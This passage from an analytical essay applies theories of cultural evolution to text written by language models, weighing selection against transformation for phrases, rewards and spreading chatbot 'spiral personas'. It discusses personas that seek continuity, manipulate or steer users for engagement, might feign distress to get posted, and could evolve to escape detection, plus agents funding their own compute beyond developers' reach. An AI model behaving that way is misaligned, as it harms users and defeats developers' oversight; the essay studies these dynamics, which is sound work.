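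In 1999, Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia rejected an evolutionary approach to culture, though Godfrey-Smith doesn't find their case conclusive. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009), a change in how common cultural traits are isn't enough to show that culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanisms that caused the change.

Darwin also used selection sparingly to explain culture. According to Lewens, Darwin thought that selection among individuals produced the instinct to care for offspring, and that competition between tribes extended that care beyond the family. But he explained later improvements in moral rules by language, experience and reasoning, without mentioning selection. Talk of selection can therefore be true of a process that meets Lewontin's conditions even if selection isn't the main cause of what happened.

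### How Darwinian is the text loop?

Godfrey-Smith's view that being Darwinian is a matter of degree gives more guidance about what to expect. In his summary of the 2014 workshop on culture, Godfrey-Smith uses three dimensions that differ from the five in his book. Comprehension is how well people understand what they make and use. Centralization is how far a few people decide for everyone. Saltation means change by large jumps instead of small steps. Culture is more Darwinian when all three are low. A rough scoring for text might look like this:

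| | Comprehension | Centralization | Size of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pasting persona prompts | Often low | Low | Small when pasted, large when a chatbot rewrites the prompt |
| Public text loop | Low among people who post, higher among developers | Moderate | Usually small for a phrase, often large for a document |
| Text inside a company | High for the intended trait, low for side effects | High | As large as the developer wants |

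The answer also depends on how successful variants persist. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith separates cases in which the variants themselves reproduce from cases in which a central mechanism retains them. When an animal learns by trial and error, its brain registers the good result and produces similar behavior later, so the successful behavior doesn't itself produce more behavior. Reinforcement learning works much like this, because training changes the weights and the weights produce the next answers. A persona prompt that someone pastes into a new chat is closer to reproduction, since the new copy is made directly from the old one.

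Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about highly centralized societies, which can change by trial and error but resemble a single learning animal more than an evolving population. A company that revises one model in response to users' ratings fits that description well. It is fair to say the company selects among answers, but misleading to expect this process to share every feature of evolution in a population of finches.

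A population can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. The ancestors of our body cells competed freely as single-celled organisms. Inside a body, cells still divide and vary, but the body restrains competition between them, except in cancer. Developers would de-Darwinize the text loop if they stopped using crawled pages and trained only on text they had commissioned. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* described how the opposite could happen if AI agents paid for their own computing and ran without human support, because developers then couldn't remove an unwanted habit from them just by training it out of the next model.

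### Explaining where a text came from

Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes two kinds of explanation that selection might provide. A distribution explanation starts with a given set of variants and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain individuals of a certain kind at all.

Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can help new traits originate, because it multiplies things as well as sorting them. Suppose that a set of genes is one mutation away from producing an eye. If selection makes that set more common, the final mutation has more places to occur, so an eye becomes more likely. The botanist Hugo de Vries's comparison of selection to a sieve leaves out this effect, because a sieve only sorts what already exists.

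Text could work the same way. Suppose a persona prompt would spread much better if it told users to post the results, and one in 1,000 people who copy it happens to add such a line. The chance that anyone adds the line is about 1% if people make 10 copies, but over 99% if the prompt is popular and people make 5,000. Selection among prompts would then have helped create the improved version, even though a person wrote the new line.

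Growth in absolute numbers is enough to give useful mutations more chances to occur. When settlers' rabbits multiplied in Australia, for example, even the less fit rabbits became more numerous, so there were more rabbits in which such mutations could arise. Chatbots now write so much that the precursors of many new texts could also become more common without any selection.

Selection also adds little to the explanation if a trait can appear in a single step from any starting point. Anyone can write "goblin" without first writing something close to it. The reward could explain why the word became common in ChatGPT's answers, but not how it first appeared there. GPT-4o apparently produced whole spiral personas with very little encouragement, so we don't need a long series of selected prompts to explain their origin either.

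Selection must also happen in repeated rounds to explain how something originated. The ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined an early period when all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died out, but they didn't treat the survivors as the starting point for another round of variation. Filtering a fixed crawl of the web likewise doesn't start a new round of variation from the text that survives.

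Hintze's population of strings is probably the best candidate for an origin explanation in model-copied text. Two mutations that improved copying spread to every string in that population. If the second mutation arose in a string that already had the first, selection had made that more likely by multiplying the strings that carried the first. There is no comparable record for text on the web.

Even in human culture, selection may explain less about origins than its supporters think. One reply under *Persona Parasitology* used traditional food preparation to show that trial and error can achieve more than anyone's understanding could. In a famous case of this kind, the Tukanoan people of Amazonia make poisonous manioc tubers safe through a process that includes a two-day wait before they cook the bread. Lewens argues that blind imitation can't explain how anyone came up with an effective process,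 which also took judgment about what to learn, deliberate action, and a general taste for fermented food. People who write prompts know even more about what they are trying to achieve, so their intentions probably explain more about a prompt's origin than selection does.

### Is it useful to take the meme's point of view?

Dennett thinks memes are worth studying even if culture has nothing as exact as DNA. He regards words as the best example of memes. A child may hear a new word three times, first as a strange sound, then as a familiar one, and then in a context that helps with the meaning. Those three uses may be enough for the child to remember the word and later say it. Dennett is happy to count all three as parents of the child's version of the word.

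This partly solves the problem of too many parents for a model that learns a phrase from thousands of pages. A child who hears a word from three speakers can pick up their unusual pronunciation, but a model is less likely to inherit a peculiarity of any one page.

Dennett's stronger argument is that taking the meme's point of view leads us to ask who or what benefits when something spreads. A text can spread even if it harms its readers, and Douglas applies this to personas. A persona that seems to suffer, or does suffer, might get more attention than a contented one. Such distress could be sincere and still be common because it gets people to post. Someone who looked only at users' interests might miss this explanation.

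Godfrey-Smith, like Boudry and Friederich, accepts the idea of memes mainly where people copy without much understanding. By that standard, the idea fits a string of symbols that users paste without knowing what it means better than it fits a training set that a developer has carefully checked. Godfrey-Smith also expects talk of memes to be more useful in informal summaries than in building theories, and he agrees with Sperber that the idea would become trivial if "meme" meant anything that recurs in culture.

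### Do we need to know why people share a text?

The critic who thought Lopez had neglected users' motives was really asking whether describing how something spreads can explain much by itself. The reader who disagreed was pleased that Lopez had left out the users' beliefs, and would rather have had one good book on how ideas replicate than at least ten good books on Christian doctrine.

The critic replied that the mechanics consist largely of people choosing to pass the text on, so an analysis that treats people as black boxes can't be used to predict how far a new text will spread. Lopez added that altruism was only part of the motive. Many users felt hopeful and important because the chatbot had told them they were among the first to see a new era.

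The critic is right about new texts, but measurements can partly make up for not knowing people's reasons. The Value Dynamics forecasts worked fairly well without explaining the judge's preferences. Similarly, someone who knew how often users posted each of two kinds of persona this month could estimate next month's mix.

Those estimates would become unreliable when conditions changed. Biologists can measure the advantage of dark moths in a sooty forest without knowing that birds eat the pale ones, but they need to know this to foresee what happens when the soot disappears. If people post a persona's messages because they think it is suffering, a news story that convinces them otherwise could suddenly remove its advantage. We can use a theory of selection to work out how quickly an advantage changes a population, but we need to understand the people posting the messages to know where the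 advantage comes from and when it will end.

### Is selection the wrong main explanation?

Sperber and others accept that selection sometimes occurs in culture, but think that other processes usually explain more. Claidière and colleagues describe three nested kinds of model. The broadest kind tracks how common different types are, selectional models are a subset of these, and replicative models are a subset of selectional models. They think selectional models have produced substantial progress, but partly by leaving out how people reconstruct what they pass on. A selectional model of the text loop could similarly leave out what the language model contributes.

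Counting phrases doesn't require assuming natural selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, discusses models from the study of how genes and culture evolve together. Some of these models track cultural variants without assuming that natural selection acts on them, and Houkes doubts that they add much explanation. A chart of how often language models use "delve" has the same limitation, because selection, attraction (a shared tendency to produce the same form) or a change in training could produce the same curve.

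It isn't clear how far this position conflicts with the others. Godfrey-Smith's workshop summary suggests that some of the disagreement is about scale. Individuals may rebuild what they hear, as Sperber says, while the population still changes as if good variants were being copied. But if individuals are clever enough to work out good choices for themselves, selection also matters less at the population scale.

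*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) also treats selection and transformation as different dynamics. Lewens wants to combine them and compares this with biology, where an organism's development makes some variations easier to produce and selection acts on the results. This seems the most sensible approach to model-written text. A model's training makes some personas and phrases easy to write, and readers, developers or rewards favor some of them. Which of these matters more will depend on the case. For the "not just X" construction, the simplest explanation is that chatbots use it a lot and write a growing share of the web. For goblins, the evidence for selection through a reward is much stronger.

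A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* proposed a less biological explanation for the spiral personas. The commenter argued that vaguely spiritual nonsense is common in training data and that some users find it extremely engaging. A model rewarded during training for engagement or upvotes would learn to produce it and to steer receptive users towards it. The seeds and coded messages would then be mostly superficial.

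If this is right, it counts against selection among personas that pass from user to user, but not against selection in general, because a reward that makes engaging answers more likely selects answers during training. The commenter and Douglas disagree about which population selection acted on. This matters in practice because removing manifestos from the web would do little if the reward was the cause.

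### A test: Douglas's predictions

*Persona Parasitology*, which appeared in February 2026, is useful because Douglas said in advance what would count against the idea. Three parasitologists read the essay and found it broadly sensible as parasitology. The main prediction comes from a trade-off that parasites face. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it spreads less if the host dies or becomes isolated too soon. Parasites that spread in different ways should therefore do different amounts of harm, which biologists call virulence. Douglas applies this to personas:

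| Route | What the persona needs from the user | Harm to users that the route allows |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To keep coming back | Little |
| Posts that recruit other users | To stay well enough to post convincingly | More, especially if a crisis attracts attention |
| Training data | To upload the text once | A great deal |
| Messages between models | Nothing | No limit from selection |

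The comparison with biology in the first row is doubtful. A parasite that spreads by close contact still has to reach new hosts, but a persona that spends a year with one user may have survived without reproducing. It has reproduced only if each new chat counts as a new host.

Douglas makes four predictions:

- Distinct strains should appear within about a year, suited to different routes and different kinds of people.
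- Personas should converge on behavior that helps them spread, such as seeking continuity, while decoration such as spirals changes more.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones that escape detection should appear within months.
- Harm should split into very mild cases and severe ones, with fewer in between.

Douglas considers the prediction about strains the easiest to falsify. If the personas still had the same dynamics, look and audience in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Individual personas using several routes at once would count against the comparison with parasites.

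It is now late 2026, and nobody seems to have published the survey needed to check this. The few existing reports describe the personas' declining numbers, not differences between strains. Douglas wrote that differences might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed niche. The prediction about strains therefore remains unresolved, and a decline makes it harder to test.

How much a uniform result would mean depends on how often people copy the prompts. If a generation takes a week and copying is perfect, a variant with a 10% advantage could grow from 1% of prompts to about 38% in the roughly 43 weeks between February and December. With one generation a month, it would reach only 2.6%, although a variant with a twofold advantage would reach 91%. The training-data route has had at most about three generations since the spiral personas became common in April 2025, so hardly anything could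 have adapted to it yet.

Personas could also stay alike because models turn every version back into much the same character, even if users strongly prefer some versions. Uniformity would then show that selection had little lasting effect, but not that it was weak. Differences between personas on Reddit and Discord wouldn't prove selection, because people on the two sites might have asked for different things. To demonstrate selection, a researcher would have to show that, within one site, versions with a certain feature left more descendants, and that the descendants kept the feature.

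The other predictions are also hard to check. Douglas points out a difference between ideas and diseases that may weaken the prediction about decoration. Pathogens often change their surfaces quickly to evade immune systems, but Christianity has kept some of its imagery for thousands of years. Anyone counting Reddit posts would have trouble distinguishing personas that had become good at avoiding detection from personas that had died out. Users are also least likely to report the mildest cases.

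### Can a model improve a message without selection?

One objection to Douglas's predictions is that language models can reason. A commenter argued that parasites change almost entirely through selection because they have no better method, whereas an AI that can predict what people like, or test messages on another model, could improve a message directly. Another commenter thought that a capable AI could adopt parasitic behavior as a tactic and drop it when it stopped working, without generations of gradual change.

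Douglas had already listed this as a way the comparison might fail. If a persona's instructions include trying different approaches to see what works, it could adapt faster than biological selection would allow. The person who mentioned food preparation was replying to the first commenter. They argued that selection might still produce much of the adaptation, because any single AI can consider only a small part of what might be written and gets worse feedback than a large number of people trying things out. They were very unsure about this.

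In his account of the mind, Godfrey-Smith rejects the view that every adaptive change must consist of variation and selection. Natural selection built human brains, but brains can plan and use logic, and don't have to test every idea by acting on it. A language model could likewise acquire its ability to persuade through selection, by being rewarded during training, and then write a persuasive message by reasoning.

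How well models can foresee which messages will spread matters for Douglas's predictions. Suppose a model writes ten versions of a persona prompt and, before anyone sees them, ranks them by how far it expects them to spread. If its favorite usually spreads furthest, foresight can explain much of what Douglas attributes to selection. If its ranking is no better than chance and people's choices decide which versions survive, then selection among texts is a real part of the explanation. This experiment would be fairly cheap to run with harmless messages, and it could be repeated as models improve. A model that becomes better at such forecasts could produce in a single step the evasive personas Douglas expects, leaving no lineage of gradually improving prompts for researchers to find.
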